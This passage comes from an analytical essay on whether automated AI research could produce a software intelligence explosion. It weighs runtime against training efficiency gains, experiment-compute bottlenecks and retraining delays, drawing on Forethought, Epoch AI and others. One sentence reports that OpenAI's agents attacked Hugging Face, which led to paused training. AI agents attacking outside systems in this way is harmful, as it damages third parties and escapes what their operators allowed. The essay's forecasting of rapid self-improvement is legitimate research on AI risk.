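None of this applies to a task on which $Q(k)$ is zero for every $k$. Longer reasoning doesn't help there, so the developer can use a runtime gain only on other tasks. In Tadepalli's model, where tasks are complements, the remaining tasks that only humans can do would still limit progress.

Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, has let models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of running compute. McFadyen and colleagues report another probable limit on what running compute can achieve, in a simulated 32-step cyberattack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 100 million tokens, stopped making progress well short of the end, and a later model got much further.

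Models can do other tasks only with some minimum amount of thinking. Here, cheaper running can increase the share of tasks that are automated, because the developer can then afford that minimum. A runtime gain could therefore help with both of Tadepalli's conditions. Nobody knows which kind of task is more common in AI research. TasteVal doesn't answer this question for the most original work, because none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the human submissions did either.

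### Whether the best researchers stay expensive

The best available performance has become more expensive, even as the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, and they estimate that the cost of running a benchmark with a frontier model has grown 3x to 18x a year. If the cost of running an automated researcher grew at that rate, a fixed stock of chips could run only a third to an eighteenth as many of the best researchers each year as the year before.

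Ord thinks this problem may last. He argues, in a series of essays that *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer outputs. Developers pay for those outputs every time they run the model, whereas they pay for training once. Using OpenAI's chart for o1, he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much running compute.

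Ord estimated the effect on costs by taking a METR chart of agents' performance against spending and dividing each task's cost by the time it takes a human. At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the agents cost $0.40 to $40 per human-hour of work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Agents that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest task lengths. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. He suspects that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were too high, but a uniform overestimate would not affect the 25-fold ratio.

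*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that a bigger task naturally takes more work. If an agent costs twice as much to run on a task that takes a human twice as long, its cost relative to a human's has not changed, and progress of that kind can continue indefinitely. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though its charts use invented data. The distinction is sound, but Ord's hourly figures already divide cost by the length of the task. The dispute is therefore about whether the hourly cost of the best agents is rising over time. Ord's sample cannot settle that, because it is small and he did not plot it against release dates.

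Epoch AI accepts that frontier models can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. In the comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 described earlier, token use fell ninefold over eight months, but cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000x figure shaky because it rests on a few points from a chart without numbers, and because better reinforcement learning methods have probably improved the returns since then.

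More recent costs favour Epoch AI's side, at least in comparison with people. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts at an average of $282 a run, including chips, against $9,123 for the experts. But the comparison with wages matters less to a developer that wants as much research as possible from a fixed stock of chips. The developer then cares more about how many copies of its best model the chips can run before a better model replaces it. If costs fall 5x to 10x a year and a new model arrives every three months, each model becomes only 1.5 to 1.8 times cheaper to run before the next one arrives. Automated research might speed up the cost reductions, but it would presumably speed up the arrival of new models too. So Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, Ord about the newest model at any given time and Epoch AI about each model a year after its release.

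The developer could then always choose between a few of the best researchers and many older ones. The difference in numbers may be large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to raise the price of frontier capabilities and push everyday users towards smaller models. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would face the same pressure in its own use of them.

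### Moving the gain into the model

Developers can turn some of the benefit of long thinking into a lasting improvement by training on reasoning traces, the records of how a model worked through problems. They let a strong model think at length, or make many attempts, and keep the traces that led to good answers. Then they train a model to produce similar reasoning, so every copy of it benefits from long thinking that was done once. The new model may be smaller, or may learn to reach the answer in fewer steps. Epoch AI cites Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning substantially more concise between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

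In the worked example, suppose that after this training a researcher does at a $k$ of 1 what used to require a $k$ of 4. The same chips can then run 10,000 researchers instead of 2,500, each still 2.5 times as productive as the original baseline. Research goes twice as fast, exactly as it would after a fourfold gain in runtime efficiency, and the gain would look like one in a price series even though it came from training. The earlier improvement, which taught models to use longer thinking, also came from training but halved the number of researchers. A training gain can therefore increase the number of researchers by shortening the thinking that a task needs, or reduce it by making longer thinking worthwhile.

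This method requires traces from problems that a model can already solve with enough effort, and the developer needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Epoch AI adds that models below a certain size probably cannot be capable general agents, however good their training examples, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. In a fast takeoff, producing the traces and retraining the model would also compete for chips with the researchers already at work.

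## Productivity studies and surveys: how many copies a better researcher is worth

Longer thinking gets more out of an existing model, while a training gain produces a better model. How much the better model adds to research depends on θ, the exchange rate between quality and number of copies, and there is little evidence about its value. The table shows how θ changes the additive condition, $r_E + \theta r_T > 1$, in the earlier example, which has runtime returns of 0.6, training returns of 0.4 and no parallel-work penalty.

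| θ | Left side of the condition | Length of three successive doublings of cumulative research, in days | Runtime returns needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 30, 34, 40 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30, 30, 30 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 30, 23, 17 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 30, 17, 10 | none |

At a θ of 3, training gains contribute 1.2 and could sustain the acceleration alone. At 0.5 they contribute only 0.2.

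### Where the figure of 2 comes from

Forethought asks how many doublings of parallel copies would be as useful as one doubling of effective training compute. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2 because they give the experiments more weight.

A footnote explains that both figures are sums:

$$\theta = N + 0.5$$

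$N$ is the number of times output per unit of running compute doubles when effective training compute doubles. It is about 1.2 in the toy experiments and 2.0 in the human studies. The 0.5 comes from the square-root rule, under which a developer who doubles effective compute through better methods, instead of more chips, gets a model that needs $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as much compute to run.

That 0.5 applies when the gain saves data and parameters equally. The total is $N$ (1.2 to 2.0) if the gain saves only data, and $N+1$ (2.2 to 3.0) if it saves only parameters. Whether the gain saves data or parameters therefore matters at least as much as the choice between toy experiments and human studies.

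An $N$ of 1.2 means that a model with ten times the effective training compute does as much with one unit of running compute as the old model did with 16. Small experiments can measure this trade-off directly. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which also relies on a study of the trade-off, gives a similar range for $N$ of 1 to 2. These estimates are weak when extrapolated far, because Villalobos and Atkinson found that most such trade-offs extend over only about a factor of ten, whereas a software intelligence explosion could involve a factor of a million.

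The human evidence at least concerns real work, but using it requires converting a difference between people into a difference in training compute, and nobody knows how much computation went into training a person. A rough calculation elsewhere in Forethought's paper equates a doubling of the computation in lifetime learning with about 30 IQ points. If a conversion like this is wrong by a factor of two, so is $N$. People also differ in experience and motivation, and researchers studying productivity can easily mistake these differences for differences in ability.

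Whether θ is 1.7 or 2.5 changes Forethought's central result. Its median r, after all adjustments, is 1.2 with a θ of 2. If r changes in proportion to θ, a θ of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, right at the threshold, and a θ of 2.5 gives about 1.5.

### Speed, numbers and a survey of five researchers

Forethought's comparison between extra copies and faster thinking uses an exponent of 0.5 on labour and a parallel-work penalty of 0.6. If $n$ is the increase in their number and $v$ the increase in their speed, the pace of software progress rises by

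$$\left(n^{0.6}\,v\right)^{0.5} = n^{0.3}\,v^{0.5}$$

Thirty times as many researchers therefore multiply the pace by $30^{0.3} = 2.8$, and thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by $30^{0.5} = 5.5$. Together they multiply it by 15. To get the same 5.5-fold gain just by adding researchers, a developer would need $30^{1/0.6}$, or about 290, times as many.

Both factors of 30 come from Forethought's definition of full automation, which replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the human and think 30 times as fast. In a survey of five AI researchers, estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress ranged from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it converts that mean into a 10x speed-up in software progress. When the same researchers estimated individual sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs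 or smaller-scale experiments, the mean rose to 14x, or 28x for software.

The model's 15x falls between the two results, but this is weak support for it. The respondents were guessing about a situation nobody has seen, and the average nearly tripled when the question changed. If the parallel-work penalty stays at 0.6, the individual answers of 2x and 20x imply labour exponents of about 0.25 and 0.68. The survey also gives no direct evidence about the value of greater ability, because the imagined systems are only as capable as the people they replace.

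One comparison in Forethought's paper does bear on ability. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* estimates a 5x speed-up from a "superhuman coder", which Davidson and Houlden consider roughly similar to the system they define, and 417x from a superhuman AI researcher. The superhuman AI researcher is as numerous and as fast as Forethought's system, but matches the best human researcher. With Forethought's exponents, achieving this 83-fold increase by adding copies alone would take about 2.5 million times as many. These are forecasters' estimates, so they are better evidence of what some people expect from research ability than of its actual effect.

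### What a millionfold gain would buy

Forethought starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and applies Ryan Greenblatt's guess about a millionfold increase in effective compute. The result is 30 million systems, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each new system also surpasses the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses the median expert.

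The thousandfold increase in copies fits the square-root rule. If software makes models a million times more efficient to run, but the best model is 1,000 times larger, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many copies.

Greenblatt doesn't estimate how many copies the gain in ability is worth, but Forethought's θ implies a number. If each doubling of effective compute is worth two doublings of the workforce, a millionfold gain in effective compute is worth a trillionfold increase in copies. Dividing that increase by the other two parts gives the share that has to come from ability. The last column doesn't include the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

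| Part of the gain | Equivalent increase in copies | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many copies | 1,000x | 8x |
| Thinking four times as fast | 10x | 2x |
| Greater ability (the remainder) | 100 million x | 250x |
| Total at a θ of 2 | 1 trillion x | 4,000x |

Most of the value assigned to the gain is therefore in the part hardest to estimate. Another of Greenblatt's guesses makes the 250x more concrete. He equates the improvement in ability with rising eight factors of ten in the rankings of a profession. Forethought treats the median technical employee of a frontier AI company as about the thousandth best in the world, so going from median to top expert is a rise of three factors of ten. The whole improvement is about 2.7 such steps.

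For θ to be 2, each step has to speed up research about eightfold, meaning that a laboratory staffed entirely by top experts would have to progress about eight times as fast as one of the same size staffed by median experts. If it were only four times as fast, θ would be about 1.6. If ability added nothing, the extra copies and speed would still give a θ of about 0.67. Research managers could have an informed opinion about the value of top experts, but no one could have one about the value of a trillion copies.

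### Whether enough copies can replace ability

Tadepalli would reject the entries in the middle column. If no number of first-year students can replace a leading researcher, no fixed θ exists. Substitution is more plausible within a task that the weaker researcher can already do, and Tadepalli's model allows it there. A training gain therefore has an exchange rate if it improves such work, but not if it makes a new kind of work possible.

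A modeller can defend a fixed θ by claiming only that each improvement in researchers' ability is worth as much as the last, without claiming that a crowd could match a genius. Some number of average researchers can usually keep up with someone slightly better than average. Suppose this difference in ability is worth three times as many researchers. With an exponent of 0.3, it raises the pace of research by a factor of 1.39. If each further improvement of the same size has the same effect, ten of them make research 27 times as fast. The equivalent number of copies is 59,000, but this is only a unit of account.

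That claim could be wrong in either direction. Improvements beyond the human range would be worth more than it implies if a researcher better than anyone before found valuable ideas that everyone else had missed, which might happen. They would be worth less on problems where even excellent judgement can't replace experimental results. Productivity studies cannot settle this, because they cover only the human range.

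Measuring a better researcher's value in copies also creates a problem for models with a single measure of software. Runtime efficiency lets more copies run on the same hardware, while better training makes each copy more capable, which is only equivalent to adding copies. A single measure gives both the same returns, even though actual copies may become much less useful as their number grows.

### When extra copies stop helping

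Trammell (2026) disputes the usual models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. His article, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to identify, implement and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

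Trammell therefore adds another limit on research. Progress depends either on the supply of research inputs or on what he calls parallelisation technology, whichever is scarcer. The term covers the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. For a software loop that would otherwise accelerate, Trammell distinguishes these cases:

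- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual result still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot make it rise indefinitely.

Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually kept up in the past. If so, historical data could show strong returns to research without showing how soon a much larger workforce would reach the limit to parallelisation.

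The speed-up from parallel work is limited partly by steps that have to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law, under which such steps set a hard upper bound on that speed-up. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even unlimited parallel workers can finish it at most ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a constant parallel-work penalty of 0.75, but a note crediting Trammell describes how the penalty could worsen. A growing workforce would take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, until additional researchers could do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments.

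The rest comes from coordination. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) analyses two mathematical models in which researchers either produce knowledge or absorb what others have produced. As a community grows, each additional researcher adds less to the speed of progress, and it becomes best for everyone to spend more time absorbing. AI researchers might avoid some of this loss because, as Trammell notes, new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

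*AgentRxiv* (2025) provides a small example of duplicated work. Three parallel automated laboratories wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 per cent accuracy on their task, while a single laboratory reached 78.2 per cent with 40 papers. The parallel laboratories reached performance milestones sooner, but sometimes tested similar ideas before they could see one another's results. A difference of 1.6 points between two set-ups is too little evidence to estimate a penalty for duplication, especially since the remaining improvements may have been harder to find.

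A limit on parallel work affects the two channels differently. Suppose the penalty λ in the opening example falls from 1 to 0.5, while a better researcher still speeds up progress just as much. Both $r_E$ and $r_T$ halve, but θ doubles from 2 to 4 because copies are less useful and it takes more of them to match the better researcher. The training term, $\theta r_T$, therefore stays at 0.8, while the runtime term drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Their sum falls from 1.4 to 1.1. If extra copies added nothing, only the 0.8 would remain and progress would slow down. A high θ can therefore mean that copies have become less valuable while the value of ability hasn't changed.

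Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size grows with better coordination tools. The same experiment could measure θ if researchers ran it with two models whose effective training compute was known. They would count how many agents using the weaker model match the progress of one using the stronger model in the same time. If no number of weaker agents were enough, no finite θ would describe that problem.

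## Laboratory spending data: what scarce compute for experiments does to each channel

No matter how many agents work on a problem, they have to test their ideas, which in AI research usually means training a model. A developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between training the next model, running experiments and running the automated researchers who design them (again ignoring the chips used to serve customers).

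Experiments already take a large share of AI companies' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs behind released models made up only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

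Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 for training, 6,000 for experiments and 3,000 for running researchers. It could use a twofold efficiency gain in several ways:

| Use of the gain | Researchers | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime gain, spent on copies | Twice as many | Same number |
| Runtime gain, spare chips moved to experiments | Same number | 25 per cent more |
| Training gain, model of the same capability | Same quality | 2.2 times as many |
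| Training gain, better model, experiments as large as before | Better | Same number |
| Training gain, better model, experiments at the old capability level | Better | Twice as many |

The second option can increase experiments by at most 50 per cent, because even if running the AI researchers took no compute, the developer could add only 3,000 chips to the 6,000 already used for experiments. If the developer doesn't move chips this way, a runtime gain adds labour but does not increase the supply of experiments, unless the experiments consist mostly of running a model, as in much reinforcement learning. A training gain can ease the limits on both labour and experiments, as in the last row, but only if experiments at the old capability level show what will work in the better model.

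### What four laboratories' spending implies

If labour can make up for scarce experiments, the limit matters much less. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far labour can do this, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their σ is an elasticity of substitution like the one in Tadepalli's model, but between labour and compute for experiments. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

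Their method relies on prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a laboratory that keeps its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher. The size of the response gives σ:

$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{researchers}} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}$$

This gives a σ of 2.58. When the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages, compute per researcher rose roughly 380-fold, as if the laboratories were readily replacing people with chips.

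The second specification measures experiments in a different unit. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the biggest models, then experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. The number a laboratory can run is

$$X = m \times \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{training compute}}$$

where $m$ allows for extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, $m$ is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu then added training compute to the regression, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which no amount of labour can replace a missing experiment.

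The two results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments that keep pace with the largest training runs became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow to use a thousand times as much of it. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one that grows with the largest runs costs 100 times as much. If the relevant experiments are fixed in size, laboratories bought more compute because it was cheap. If they have to grow with the largest runs, laboratories kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments because extra researchers could not replace them.

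| Sample or method (standard errors in brackets) | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A simulation-based method gives larger standard errors for the main estimates, 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. Two standard errors on either side of each estimate gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and anything up to about 0.7 for frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative versions as qualitatively similar, but this is less accurate for the last row, where the first specification gives a value slightly below 1, on the other side of the threshold in their model.

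They also argue that if the first specification were right, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. This seems a weak argument for the second specification. They had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The added variable is therefore just a multiple of the numerator of the ratio that the regression is meant to explain, and adding it could change the estimate even if the first specification were right.

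Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI's research compute was closer to nine times its final training compute. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect either estimate if the true ratio was constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such a change, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

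Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Cunningham also write in their METR note that they don't find the evidence overwhelming for any proposed bottleneck, including experiments.

### Two cases for the runtime channel

In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms increase the number of copies that a fixed stock of chips can run, so their conditions for an explosion apply most directly to the runtime channel. If σ is above 1, the usual condition of returns above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, the returns count only in proportion to labour's weight in research, which is also how Forethought's labour exponent works. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumes a σ of 1 between scientists and compute. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly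 implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

The runtime returns of 0.6 in the earlier example are too low to use here, because that loop would slow down even with unlimited experiments. Suppose instead that runtime returns are 1.4, researcher quality and experiment compute stay fixed, there is no parallel-work penalty, and labour and experiments start with equal weight.

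| Labour and experiments | Pace of research with 100 times as many copies | Length of five successive doublings of cumulative research, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments not needed | 100x | 30, 23, 17, 13, 10 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 30x | 30, 33, 33, 30, 26 |
| Middle case (σ = 1) | 10x | 30, 37, 45, 56, 69 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 2x | 30, 46, 81, 154, 303 |

With substitutes, progress slows a little at first because half of it still depends on the fixed supply of experiments. Once there are about six times as many copies, labour matters enough that progress speeds up and keeps speeding up. With complements, even unlimited copies could only double the pace, so the runtime channel cannot sustain an acceleration. The first few months in the two middle rows look so similar that an observer might have trouble telling an eventual acceleration from a permanent slowdown.

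### Whether training gains stretch the experiments

The training channel has a way around the limit that the runtime channel mostly lacks. Let κ be the number of times the supply of useful experiments doubles when training efficiency doubles. If labour and experiments are complements, the scarcer of the two eventually sets the pace, so a lasting acceleration requires both

$$r_E + \theta r_T > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa\, r_T > 1$$

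Runtime returns do not appear in the second condition. If experiments have to be as large as the final training run, κ is 0, because a better training method does not reduce the compute needed for a full-sized experiment on the same chips. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that an efficiency gain that applies equally to experiments and training runs does not remove this bottleneck. If experiments at a fixed capability level remain useful, κ is 1. With the training returns of 0.4 in the earlier example, κ would have to be above 2.5 to meet the condition. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, just over 0.5 would be enough, although that estimate comes from years in which compute was growing fast.

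One reply to the bottleneck argument is that small experiments can often predict large ones. Chinchilla's design came from runs on much smaller models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such extrapolation. But small tests can underrate methods such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Extrapolation also has to keep improving, because a one-off rise in $m$ from 100 to 1,000 gives the developer ten times as many useful experiments but then leaves that number fixed.

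The other reply is that better researchers choose better experiments, so κ could be above 1. The best evidence is probably TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5 needed less than half as much experimental compute at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort. That improvement came from compute used to run the model, so a developer can also use a runtime gain to get more from its experimental compute. To do so, it has to use the gain for longer thinking instead of more copies, which don't help in this way if they all propose the same mediocre experiment.

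Laboratories with few chips are a looser comparison. Epoch AI notes that scarcity pushes them towards risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and credits DeepSeek with several innovations that show good judgement. It also notes that richer laboratories can more easily test whether a method works at scale, which a fixed stock of chips would make difficult. Current agents are weak where quality would help most. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgement and planning experiments among their remaining problems.

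### Research that needs few experiments

The analysis so far has assumed that every kind of research needs the same experiments, which understates the potential of the runtime channel. An engineer who writes faster code for running a model can time it on an existing model, while testing a new training method requires a training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as optimising how models run, than with work that takes many, such as designing new architectures.

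If research on runtime efficiency needed no experiments that use scarce compute, runtime returns above 1 would be enough for runtime efficiency to accelerate, even with σ near zero. Research on training efficiency would still be bottlenecked by compute for experiments.

This work is not yet easy for agents, even though checking the results takes little compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing code for running and serving models, compared with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs.

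### Spending since agents joined the work

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, and they assume that AI did no research before 2025. By August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month. OpenAI links this rise to greater availability of compute as well as to its agents, so it doesn't show that labour can replace compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Nobody has yet observed a laboratory adding this much AI labour while its compute stayed fixed.

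Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to estimate that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and internal use. The share was at least 51 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic does not separate spending on experiments from spending on running its own agents, which is the division that matters here.

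A survey at OpenAI comes closer to measuring the trade-off. To keep their coding agents for three months, researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad and σ is 1, compute has about 1.4 times the weight of people in their research. But these answers are guesses about a hypothetical, and "compute" may include what the agents themselves use. The answers also give the relative weight at only one point, so they can't be used to estimate σ.

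Estimating σ from a survey would require asking managers about much larger changes than the doublings Cunningham and colleagues propose. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises the pace of research by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those gains apart. With ten times as many researchers, the gains are 82 and 333 per cent. A laboratory could also estimate σ by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomised amounts of labour and experimental compute, and using AI labour to keep the cost down.

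## Simulations with retraining: how soon each kind of gain takes effect

A developer can install faster serving code (the software that runs a model to answer requests) on chips already in use and run more automated researchers the same day. A better pretraining method has no effect until the developer has trained a new model with it, which usually takes about three months. The growth equations in the earlier sections do not include this delay, so both kinds of gain take effect immediately in them.

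### Gains that need little or no training

Several kinds of improvement fall between these two cases. The wait depends mostly on how much training the developer has to do:

| Gain | What the developer has to do first | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster serving code, better caching, sending easy tasks to smaller models | Install it | More researchers |
| Better prompts, tools and scaffolding | Update the software around the model | Better researchers |
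| Quantisation | Convert the existing model's parameters and test the result | More researchers |
| Distillation | Train a smaller model to imitate the existing one | More researchers |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Train the existing model further | Better researchers |
| Better pretraining methods, data or architecture | Train a new model from scratch | Better researchers, and sometimes more of them |

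Quality can sometimes improve without a training run. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI agents in unfamiliar, game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its internal reasoning between moves, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model itself had not changed. A developer can make this kind of gain only once, because afterwards no discarded reasoning is left to recover.

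Further training of an existing model may also produce large gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. But Forethought warns that further training may have strongly diminishing returns if the base model, the product of pretraining, stays the same.

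### How long a training run takes

The most recent figure is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days but gives no source for this. OpenAI said it was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

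The press figure is at least in line with the training times of earlier models. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 and 90 for Grok 3 in 2025. It estimates that frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but most of that growth seems to have come before GPT-4. If runs had kept lengthening at that rate after GPT-4, Astra's would have taken about ten months.

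Very long runs are wasteful because the developer could have waited for better methods and chips. Suppose a run has to end on a certain date and uses the methods and chips available when it starts. If efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate $g$, a run of length $L$ provides

$$\text{effective training compute} \propto L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is greatest when $L$ is $1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that training algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, which gives a best length of 8.6 months.

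On a fixed stock of chips, only the 3x yearly growth in training efficiency remains, and the best length for a training run rises to about 11 months. The best length then shrinks as software progress speeds up. A three-month run becomes too long once training efficiency grows about 3.6 times as fast as the 3x trend, or 1.7 times as fast as the trend if it is already 10x a year. The rule probably overstates the best length for automated research, because it leaves out the benefit of having a better researcher sooner.

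Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x. This measures overall progress rather than training efficiency alone, but it suggests that developers may not yet have much reason to shorten their training runs.

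Factors other than computing time can also delay training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed larger reinforcement-learning runs until 28 August 2026 while it set stricter safety and security requirements.

### Shortening the runs as progress speeds up

Tom Davidson examined the delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a loop without retraining, in which software has to double $N$ times before the pace of software progress doubles. He roughly estimates that $N$ is 5, but says it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

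Retraining adds a second step to the loop, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast only if both steps do. The developer can halve the training time by spending a twofold gain in training efficiency on speed, but that gain is then no longer available to make the model better. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five:

$$N \;\rightarrow\; N+1$$

The extra doubling doesn't change the threshold for acceleration, because if a finite number of doublings is enough to double the pace, adding one still leaves a finite number. The extra doubling matters most when progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. The table assumes that the first doubling of software takes 30 days and that software has no ceiling.

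| $N$ without retraining | Days until software becomes infinite, without retraining | With retraining ($N+1$) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 102 | 71% |
| 2 | 102 | 145 | 42% |
| 5 | 232 | 275 | 19% |
| 20 | 881 | 924 | 5% |

An $N$ of 5 corresponds to an r of about 2.5. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, $N$ is 20, so retraining makes very little difference.

Davidson assumes that software improvement and training happen one after the other. In practice, researchers can keep improving software while the next model trains, so the estimate is pessimistic. He also assumes that developers can finish training faster by running it on enough chips in parallel, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

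Another problem is that Forethought's simulations measure software in equivalent copies, but only gains in training efficiency reduce the compute needed for pretraining. With an exchange rate (θ) of 2, one doubling of training efficiency equals two doublings of software in that unit. Halving the training time could therefore require up to two doublings of software, which would raise $N$ from 5 to as much as 7 and make the acceleration take 37 per cent longer instead of 19 per cent.

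#### The effect on Forethought's forecasts

Forethought later added the $N+1$ rule to the simulations that Davidson and Houlden used to forecast the size of an intelligence explosion. The starting speed already accounted for training time, so the rule affects only how that speed changes afterwards.

| Progress compressed into one year or less | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
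| At least 3 years | 57% | 56% |
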